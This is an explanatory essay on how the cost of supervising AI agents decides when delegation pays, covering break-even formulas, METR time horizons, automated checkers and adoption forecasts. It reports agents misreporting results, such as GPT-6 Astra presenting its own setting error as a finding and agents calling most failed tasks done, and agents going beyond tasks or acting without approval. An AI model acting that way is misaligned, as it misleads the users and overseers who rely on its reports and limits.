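None of the models met Epoch AI's standard, but its staff could still save time by repairing an agent's draft instead of starting over. Delegation is then worthwhile when the draft saves more time than it takes to instruct the agent and check its output. The break-even threshold is still (s + v)/C, but it now applies to the share of the work the draft saves, not to the agent's success rate.

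Suppose a research report takes a person eight hours to write. Instructing an agent takes half an hour, and checking its draft takes an hour and a half. To make up for those two hours, the draft has to save at least a quarter of the work.

| Share of the work the draft saves | Time to finish it | Total time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
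| 25% | 6 hours | 8 hours | None |
| 20% | 6.4 hours | 8.4 hours | −0.4 hours |

A draft that meets 65% of the requirements could belong in any of these rows. It saves 65% of the work only if every requirement takes equally long to meet, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mostly the easier ones. In research design, for instance, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. If the formatting and background reading are done but the hard thinking isn't, the draft may save little work.

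An early mistake can also take longer to fix than several late ones, such as a badly labeled chart or a missing reference, because it affects the work that follows. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. To fix this, a person would have to change the setting, repeat the affected runs, redo the analysis and rewrite the conclusions.

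The quality standard can make an even larger difference. GDPval's formula sends every output back to the expert unless it beats a professional's, although many jobs don't need work that good. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost. These experts most often rated the output acceptable but worse than the professional's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

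If the standard were lowered so that experts redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 39% to about 82% with no change in the model. The expected time would fall from 360 minutes to about 185, and the speedup would increase from 1.12 times to 2.2 times.

A lower standard is riskier if it also leads people to check less. About 3% of the losing outputs, or roughly one task in 55, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Over 55 tasks, the lower standard would save about 200 hours, but a single catastrophic mistake that slipped through could take longer than that to put right, which would cancel the gain. This is unlikely for a marketing brochure, but not for medical or legal work.

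### When agents misreport their results

People could skip most of the checking if agents reliably reported their failures, but agents often don't. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, its own settings caused missing answers, which it presented as a key finding about what the tested models could do. The result looked plausible in the write-up, so a reader would have had to look at the individual runs or the settings to find the mistake.

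False reports of success are also common in routine office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on tasks that involve several business applications. In one analysis, agents running Anthropic's Opus reported the task as done in 72% of their failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Google's Gemini. These percentages cover only failed tasks, so they don't show how often a report of success is false.

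Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and always reports its successes correctly. If it also reports 84% of its failures as successes, it will report success on 92% of tasks, and only 54% of those reports will be true. A user who already knew that the agent succeeds half the time learns almost nothing from such a report, so it saves them little checking.

Suppose the task takes 60 minutes by hand, 5 to instruct the agent and 20 to check. If the agent's reports were always right, the user could skip checking, and the expected time would be 35 minutes. With the misleading reports, the user has to check 92% of the outputs, and the expected time is about 53 minutes, only slightly less than the 55 minutes it would take if the agent reported nothing. Accurate reports would save more time here than raising the success rate from 50% to 75%.

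An agent's reports can help even if it gets some cases wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agents had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents gave a verdict and stated how confident they were, and a set policy determined which cases a clinician had to review.

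| Model | Accuracy without human review | Share of cases needing review to reach 76% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

Accuracy alone is not enough to choose an agent by, because it doesn't show how much review the agent will need. The two models were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to reach the same target, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. At 10 minutes per review, the difference would be 16 hours of a clinician's time for every 1,000 cases.

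Clinicians would have had to review about a third of the cases to reach a target less than four percentage points above what either model achieved alone. The share may be this high partly because Chatrath and colleagues required statistical evidence of reliability on new cases, so a system that only just reached 76% would not have qualified.

Using another AI to check the work does not yet solve the problem for complex projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it so that its pass rate matched the human evaluators' on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when they had passed 8.33%. The human evaluators must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed.

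For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing image, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and the judge was not good at using such software.

Automated criticism is still useful before the work reaches a person. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and that adding the critic agent improved the work. The automated judge also ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. A client could use an AI critic to improve drafts or choose between two agents, but would still need to check the final result.

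Better agents may also produce failures that take longer to recognize. When the benchmark launched, 35.7% of the failed projects were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, according to Scale Labs. A client can reject a file within seconds if it won't open. By July 2026, Fable 5 could design a ring that looked much better than earlier attempts, and the evaluators noticed its poorly made prongs only when they looked more closely. If this is typical, some of the time saved by a higher success rate will go into more careful checking.

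### The failures that users have to catch

An agent may do something its user did not want even when the final output is good. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this a delegation failure. They identified 23 kinds from 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, of which 4,367 described at least one. One user, whose post they paraphrase, watches most of what the agent does because it departs from the request so often, and says the process takes several times longer than working alone.

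The number of posts doesn't show how often agents fail, because people post about many other things and are more likely to describe a failure if it was unusual or frustrating. The AI classifier that Mittal and colleagues used also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had labeled. The posts are more useful as a list of what can go wrong, and different failures add to the supervision cost in different ways:

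| What the agent does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Goes beyond the task | Check files and settings that the task should not have affected |
| Takes an important action without approval | Find out what happened and reverse it if possible |
| Falsely says that it has done something | Confirm each reported action separately |
| Keeps running without making progress | Watch for stalled runs, or lose the waiting time |

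Checking the finished document or spreadsheet would reveal few of these. An agent asked to prepare a sales report might produce a correct one and also change the customer records it was based on. The review times in GDPval cover only the finished product, so they leave out any time spent checking what else the agent did.

To find out how common the failures were, Mittal and colleagues described them to 73 experienced users of AI agents. Running without progress was among the failures users had encountered most often, and exposure of sensitive information was the one the fewest had encountered. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

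If those judgments are right, users who check quickly to save time will mostly catch the least severe failures. But the participants rated descriptions of failures, and nobody measured whether they would have noticed those failures in real work. They may also have rated some failures as severe because those failures seemed hard to notice, since undetected damage can grow.

People who had experienced a particular failure thought it was easier to notice than people who only considered it plausible did. Experience may teach users what to look for, in which case checking should get faster as they use agents more. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so someone whose agent had changed customer records without their noticing would say that this had never happened to them.

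## How task length changes the calculation

An agent that saves time on a two-hour task can waste it on a two-day one, because a longer task gives it more chances to fail. METR measures agents by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a person. In a simple model by Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, an agent that completes half of 8-hour tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long supervising the agent takes compared with doing the task yourself.

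### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, has each agent attempt every task six times, and fits a curve relating success to length. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

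Anyone who uses an agent's work unchecked on tasks at its 50% horizon will get a wrong result half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that tasks have to be four to six times shorter for 80% success, but it included too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

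An agent that succeeds on half of all tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This weakens the case for retrying after a failure. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its first attempt works on half of all tasks, but a second attempt after a failure works only one time in six. If supervising each attempt takes a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, a first attempt saves time on average, but after a failure it is faster to do the task by hand than to retry.

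METR's human completion times also come from people new to the project. Someone who knows the project well can do the task by hand in less time, so the agent has to succeed more often for delegating to be worthwhile.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

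p = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

To find the length at which an agent reaches a given success rate, rearrange the formula:

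t = h × log₂(1/p)

The agent's success rate reaches 80% on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, 95% at about 7% of that horizon and 99% at about 1.5%. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, those task lengths are 2.6 hours, 36 minutes and 7 minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second is about a quarter of the first, while Ord's curve predicts a third. Ord offered the constant rate as a rough description of one set of tasks and did not claim it would hold for others.

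### Where delegation stops paying

By the break-even rule, delegation pays when the success rate is higher than supervision's share of the time the task takes by hand. Call that share q. In the half-life model, delegation pays as long as

t < h × log₂(1/q)

For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, the limit is 16 hours if supervision takes a quarter of the task's human time, 8 hours if it takes half, and about 2.6 hours if it takes four fifths. The table shows the average hours saved per task, with losses as negative numbers:

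| Task length by hand | Success rate | Supervision takes a quarter | Supervision takes half | Supervision takes four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 hours | 71% | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 2.0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 0 | −4.0 | −8.8 |

The limit rises by one horizon each time the supervision share halves. At GDPval's review share of about 27%, this agent's limit would be about 15 hours.

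Delegating tasks close to the limit saves very little time. If supervision takes a quarter of the time needed to do the task yourself, the saving per task peaks at about 2.1 hours, for tasks of about six and a half hours, and then shrinks. As a share of the work, the saving is largest on short tasks. The formula overstates it for very short ones, because even a five-minute job requires someone to write a prompt and look at the result. The limit will be lower if long tasks need proportionally more checking, for instance because a reviewer has to trace how their many parts fit together.

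### Checkpoints and automatic tests

If an agent fails on a 16-hour task and nobody checks until the end, a person may have to redo all 16 hours of work. A checkpoint, where someone reviews the work so far before the agent continues, limits the loss to the part that went wrong. Suppose normal supervision still takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the task, spread over its parts, and each checkpoint before the end adds half an hour because reviewers have to refamiliarize themselves with the work.

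| Number of parts | Length of each part | Success rate per part | Hours saved before the extra cost | Hours saved after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 hours | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 hours | 50% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 71% | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 2 hours | 84% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 1 hour | 92% | 10.7 | 3.2 |

Adding a few checkpoints to a task that was not worth delegating makes delegation save more than a third of the work. Once the checkpoints split the task into more than about eight parts, the extra reviews take more time than they save.

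Real tasks don't always divide neatly. METR deliberately uses tasks that people can't easily split, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A part can also pass review and still be wrong for the whole, like the badly chosen output limit in Epoch AI's pilot experiment. Shorter parts may not always be more reliable, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Cutting a half-hour task into three-minute pieces would therefore do little to raise the agent's success rate.

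Automatic tests can reduce the time a person spends on each check. If they cut supervision from half of the task's human time to a quarter, the limit for the agent with the 8-hour horizon rises from 8 hours to 16, as much as it would if the agent's horizon doubled. If tests could replace the extra half hour at each checkpoint, the 16-part version would become the best in the table. An agent can also run the tests itself and fix what they catch before a person sees the work, which raises its success rate.

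Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than under automatic scoring. If an agent's time horizon is 16 hours by automatic scoring but only 8 hours for work a reviewer would accept, someone who plans with the longer figure will delegate tasks twice as long as they should.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

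Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI models were all significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

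*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another alternative, which treats a task's length as a difficulty score, much like a rating in chess. In its simplest form, the success rate is h/(h + t), with no assumption about when during a task the agent fails. For an 8-hour horizon, the three models give:

| | Constant rate | Weibull with k = 0.6 | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at which success reaches 80% | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |
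| Length at which success reaches 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Success rate on a 40-hour task | 3% | 16% | 17% |
| Limit if supervision takes a quarter | 16 hours | 25 hours | 24 hours |
| Limit if supervision takes half | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

Both alternatives make long tasks look better and short ones worse. They raise the limit by about half for work that is quick to check, but lower it when supervision takes four fifths of the time, because the limit is then the 80% horizon. Even a 16% or 17% success rate on a week-long task is too low if supervision takes a quarter of the week.

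METR found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This fits the alternatives better than the constant rate, which predicts about three times. The data don't show which curve is right at very high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's does, so nobody can yet say how short a task must be for an agent to do it safely without any checking.

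A curve of this kind can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as a run proceeds. If half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours, and the failure rate is constant within each task, the agent completes 48% of 8-hour tasks and 28% of 16-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 48% at 8 hours would give only 23% at 16. The overall failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from easy tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

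Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a 4-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an 8-hour task. The share of 4-hour tasks that an agent completes in both of two attempts should then equal the share of 8-hour tasks that it completes in one. A lower share for the 4-hour tasks would suggest that the rate falls during a task, and a higher share would suggest that it rises.

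No model in METR's public data had a clearly lower share. When Zhao compared runs started at different times, the share was clearly higher for the five strongest models in the older of two data sets and for three of five models in the newer set. But in the newer set, it was not clearly higher for any of ten models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A task's difficulty for AI might instead grow faster than the time it takes a person, which would look the same in the data.

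The cause matters little when choosing which tasks to delegate, because the overall curve gives the success rate either way. It matters more during a run. If the failure rate really fell over time, a user could watch the first hour closely and the rest less closely, but Zhao's results don't support doing that.

### Whether cheaper computing moves the limit

Some people argue that cheaper computing can't make agents worthwhile on much longer tasks, because human time accounts for most of the cost of supervising them. Adding the price of computing to the break-even rule shows when this is true. Let g be the cost of one attempt as a share of what it costs to have a person do the task. Delegation then pays when

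t < h × log₂(1/(q + g))

Suppose an agent has an 8-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at half of tasks that long. If supervision costs a quarter as much as doing the task yourself, and computing costs a tenth as much, using the agent saves money on average only for tasks shorter than about 12 hours. Free computing would raise that limit to 16 hours, while doubling the agent's horizon would raise it to 24.

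The result is different if automatic tests do all the checking, because the agent can retry until they pass and the only cost is computing. This takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If each attempt costs a tenth of the human price, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to 27 hours. Cutting the cost to a hundredth roughly doubles the limit, to 53 hours. These limits are optimistic because they assume each attempt has an independent chance of success. Retrying would not help on the kind of task where GPT-5 failed all its runs.

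If computing gets cheaper, users can also afford to improve each attempt, for instance by adding a critic agent like the one in the Center for AI Safety's tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the coding agents of some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day. For those researchers, cheaper computing could matter more than a shorter review.

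### Why current horizons are hard to measure

By early 2026, the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, so few tasks were hard enough to tell them apart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If supervising the agent takes a quarter of the effort of doing the task yourself, then under the half-life model delegation would stop being worthwhile at a task length somewhere between 11 and 132 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

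Estimates of how long tasks take humans add to the uncertainty. Times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured, and METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of improvement was much more stable, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

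METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, then under the half-life model the 80% horizon is 13 hours and the 99% horizon is 35 minutes.

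The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person usually has to check such work by thinking the problem through, so supervision takes a large share of the time on the same tasks where the models often fail.

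Records of real work also suggest much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. According to Udinmwen's summary of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from an index of general AI capabilities. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations are not METR measurements, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

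Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Together with the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, that suggests the 50% horizon is at least ten times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's original tasks. Real tasks of the same length probably vary more in difficulty than METR's, which makes length a poorer guide to what an agent can do. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If supervision took 40% as long as doing the work by hand, delegating would save time on the checks but lose time on the inference code.

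## What supervision costs imply for forecasts of agent deployment

Forecasts of how fast firms will hand work to agents depend on how much of that work people will check. Firms may adopt agents quickly once agents are reliable enough to need little checking. They may keep checking everything, so that output grows only as fast as people can review it. Or they may deploy agents without checking, which would be fast but would let errors build up unnoticed. In late 2026, AI use across the US economy was rising gradually, so it does not seem that agents were yet reliable enough to do most work with little checking. The main surveys don't measure how much AI output goes unchecked, so they can't show whether hidden errors are accumulating.

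### Three forecasts and their assumptions

The threshold forecast applies the break-even rule to the whole economy. Under this forecast, firms delegate almost none of a given kind of work until the agent's success rate passes (s + v)/C, and then they delegate most of it. How sudden the overall shift is depends on how much the thresholds differ between tasks. A rise in success rates from 50% to 60% would take delegation from nothing to everything if every task broke even somewhere between those figures, but it would make only another tenth of tasks worth delegating if the break-even points were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The rough break-even rates for GDPval's office tasks (28%) and for freelance projects that a client can judge quickly (9%) differ by a factor of three, which suggests gradual adoption overall, with jumps in particular kinds of work.

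In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argues that anyone accountable for a result has to treat AI output as a draft, so AI moves work from producing to supervising. Because of this "verification tax", he expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did around 2000, when US output per hour grew by about 3% a year. A measure that strips out the business cycle put productivity growth at only 0.2% in late 2025. But that figure predates the agents of 2026, and Frey's software example, METR's finding of a 19% slowdown, probably no longer held by the end of 2025.

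Catalini, Hui and Wu argue for the unchecked-use forecast in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026). Like Frey, who cites them, they think human checking will be scarce. Frey expects accountability to make firms check anyway, while Catalini, Hui and Wu expect competition to push firms to skip it. One of Frey's examples fits their view better. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that an AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers caught them.

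### Why checking falls behind in the model

Catalini, Hui and Wu number tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. In the simplified version of their model, each task i has two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t(i)/S

K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, w is the human wage and S is the checker's experience. The feedback delay, t(i), is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right. This is milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. The cost to verify is broader than the supervision cost because it includes the risk of being responsible for an error that nobody has found yet. Experienced checkers can often judge a result without waiting, but they are paid more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive.

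Firms use an agent when automating a task costs less than the wage. They can afford to verify the result when checking it costs less than B, the most they are willing to spend. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify.

For example, suppose tasks that are harder to automate also have longer feedback delays, and people can afford to verify the easiest 40%:

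| | Agents are cheaper | People can afford to verify | Automated and verified | Automated but unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| K doubles | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| K doubles and experience halves | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| K quadruples | 100% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

As agents improve, they do more work, and at first people verify all of it. Once agents can do more than 40% of tasks, people verify none of the additional work.

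Experience may fall because people gain it by doing the work. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on hands-on tasks or simulated practice, and fades at a constant rate. If agents take over half the hands-on work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually halves. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "missing junior loop". Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data for the next generation of agents.

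The harm depends on how much work agents do, what share of it nobody verifies, and how far it departs from what people wanted. If agents do 1,000 tasks, people verify 40% of them, and a tenth of the unverified tasks miss their purpose, the harm equals 60 wasted tasks. These failures are hard to see because the output looks fine at first, like code that passes every test but contains a security hole.

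Catalini, Hui and Wu don't consider this outcome inevitable. They recommend better monitoring tools, simulated training for checkers, and rules that make firms pay for the damage their agents do. They would also limit agents to the amount of work that firms can verify or insure.

### When a firm gains by not checking

In the rational-worker model, the worker skips checks because the employer bears most of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe the same conflict between a firm and everyone else.

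Suppose a task costs a firm $100 to do by hand. Running an agent costs $5. Checking its output costs $40 and catches every failure, and a person then redoes the failed tasks by hand. A missed failure costs the firm $300 and other people $700. If the agent fails 10% of the time, the firm's expected cost per task is $55 with checking and $35 without it, so the firm doesn't check. Including the harm to others, the expected cost is $55 with checking and $105 without it, so using the agent unchecked is worse overall than doing the task by hand.

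The firm's choice changes as the agent improves:

| Agent's success rate | Cheapest for the firm | Cheapest for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Work by hand | Work by hand |
| 45% to 80% | Use the agent and check | Use the agent and check |
| 80% to about 96% | Use the agent without checking | Use the agent and check |
| Above about 96% | Use the agent without checking | Use the agent without checking |

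All three forecasts can describe the same firm at different times. The firm starts using agents when their reliability reaches one threshold, has to pay for human checking until it reaches another, and then deploys them unchecked. The harmful period ends if agents become reliable enough, so the total damage depends on how long they take to improve from 80% to 96%. For tasks where a failure would cost other people far more than $700, the upper threshold would be much closer to 100%. If the firm had to pay for all of the harm, there would be no harmful period, because it would check whenever checking was worthwhile.

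### Objections to the model

The claim that verification stays expensive is partly true by definition. When a computer can measure what is being checked, such as whether code passes a test, Catalini, Hui and Wu reclassify the check as ordinary work that agents can do. Only what is still hard to check then counts as verification. The forecast depends on how much of that will remain, which their model can't predict.

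The measurability gap can also be misleading. If agents can do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify only the other half, the gap is zero even though nobody verifies anything agents do. Catalini, Hui and Wu recognize that the risk comes from automated tasks nobody verifies, but their equation for how agents drift away from human intentions still uses the gap.

There is also little direct evidence. Murray reports two of the figures behind the argument in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. Scores on a coding benchmark rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, and employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. The benchmark measures what agents can do, and the fall in employment could have other causes. Neither figure measures what verification costs or how much output goes unverified. The historical examples don't provide this evidence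 either. One is Zillow's home-buying business, whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses. But Zillow took on the risk itself, so the example doesn't show a firm passing harm on to others.

*Theory Slop*, a critical blog post drafted with AI help, argues that professional licensing already deters people from using unchecked work. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on what they deliver and can lose their careers over it. That risk is a good reason to expect more checking in those professions, although it didn't prevent Sullivan & Cromwell's mistake. Most software developers and office workers don't need a license, so this deterrent doesn't apply to them.

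Agents that match human judgment could still need people to verify their work, although the post also describes this as inconsistent. A capable agent may give people a false account of what it did, as agents in Zapier's tests did in most of their failures. Better judgment would make agents' mistakes rarer, but it would not give users a way to tell which reports to believe.

### Whether automated checking removes the cost

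In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, if an AI does the checking, the cost of verification falls as computing gets cheaper, eventually to almost nothing. But they assume that an AI checker has much the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Firms would then believe they had verified more of their output while hidden errors grew faster.

They assume this effect is large but don't estimate it. *Theory Slop* objects that evidence about models trained on other models' output doesn't show what happens when one model checks another. Direct tests of AI checkers are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Anthropic's automated check was far better than human testers at stopping dangerous commands, and code-reviewing agents caught many bugs that people had missed, so their blind spots differ from people's. But combining several AI reviewers added little, which suggests that they share blind spots.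 An automated judge was also much too lenient on freelance projects.

Automated checking therefore seems able to replace most human effort where a failure is easy to define, and much less of it where quality is a matter of judgment. Even in the easier cases, somebody has to find out how often the checker is wrong. If auditors examine n randomly chosen results that it passed and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. At 20 minutes per result, this takes:

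| Error rate to rule out | Results to audit | Auditing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |

A firm whose agents produce 1,000 results a month could check all of them by hand in 333 hours, so the larger audit would take as long as checking three months of results. For a firm with 100,000 results a month, the audit would take 3% of the time needed to check one month's results. Automated checking replaces work on each task with work on each system, which removes most of the work for large firms and common tasks but little of it for rare tasks. Firms also have to repeat the audit when they change the agent or the checker. An audit can't help with work whose errors take years to appear.

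### What the adoption figures show

AI use at work is rising gradually. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

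The gradual rise is evidence against a single threshold that most work has already passed, but it fits a version of the threshold forecast in which each kind of work has its own break-even point. Software, for example, has many automatic tests, and the computing firms are far ahead of the average. Two surveys suggest that developers' use of agents also nearly doubled between 2025 and April 2026, a much faster rise.

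Frey would expect a flat figure like McKinsey's if checking used up the time that AI saved. But the figure could also be flat because firms are early in their use of AI, or because they are losing the gains to errors that nobody caught. It also counts companies with any effect on profit, however small, so it would stay flat if the same 37% were gaining more each year.

All three surveys cover AI in general, so someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email counts as a user. They provide little evidence about how many firms let agents carry out whole tasks, and none about whether anyone checks the results. The closest evidence on unchecked use still comes from the company that doubled its output. Far more code there went without human review, but the records did not show a clear rise in repairs.

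### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic's own research is a test of what happens where firms adopt agents fastest. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the estimates:

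| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

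Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR itself worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

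*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions matter most for the scarce-checking forecast, because readers can't tell whether METR looked at human review or how much time review took. Review was already a bottleneck for Anthropic's Claude Code team in June, but a bottleneck may limit a gain without eliminating it.

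AI research is also unusually easy to check, because a benchmark can score the finished model automatically. Faster progress there is evidence for the threshold forecast in fields where work is easy to check, but only weak evidence about law or management. Hidden errors that leave capabilities intact, such as a security flaw in the company's systems, also wouldn't show up in the scores.

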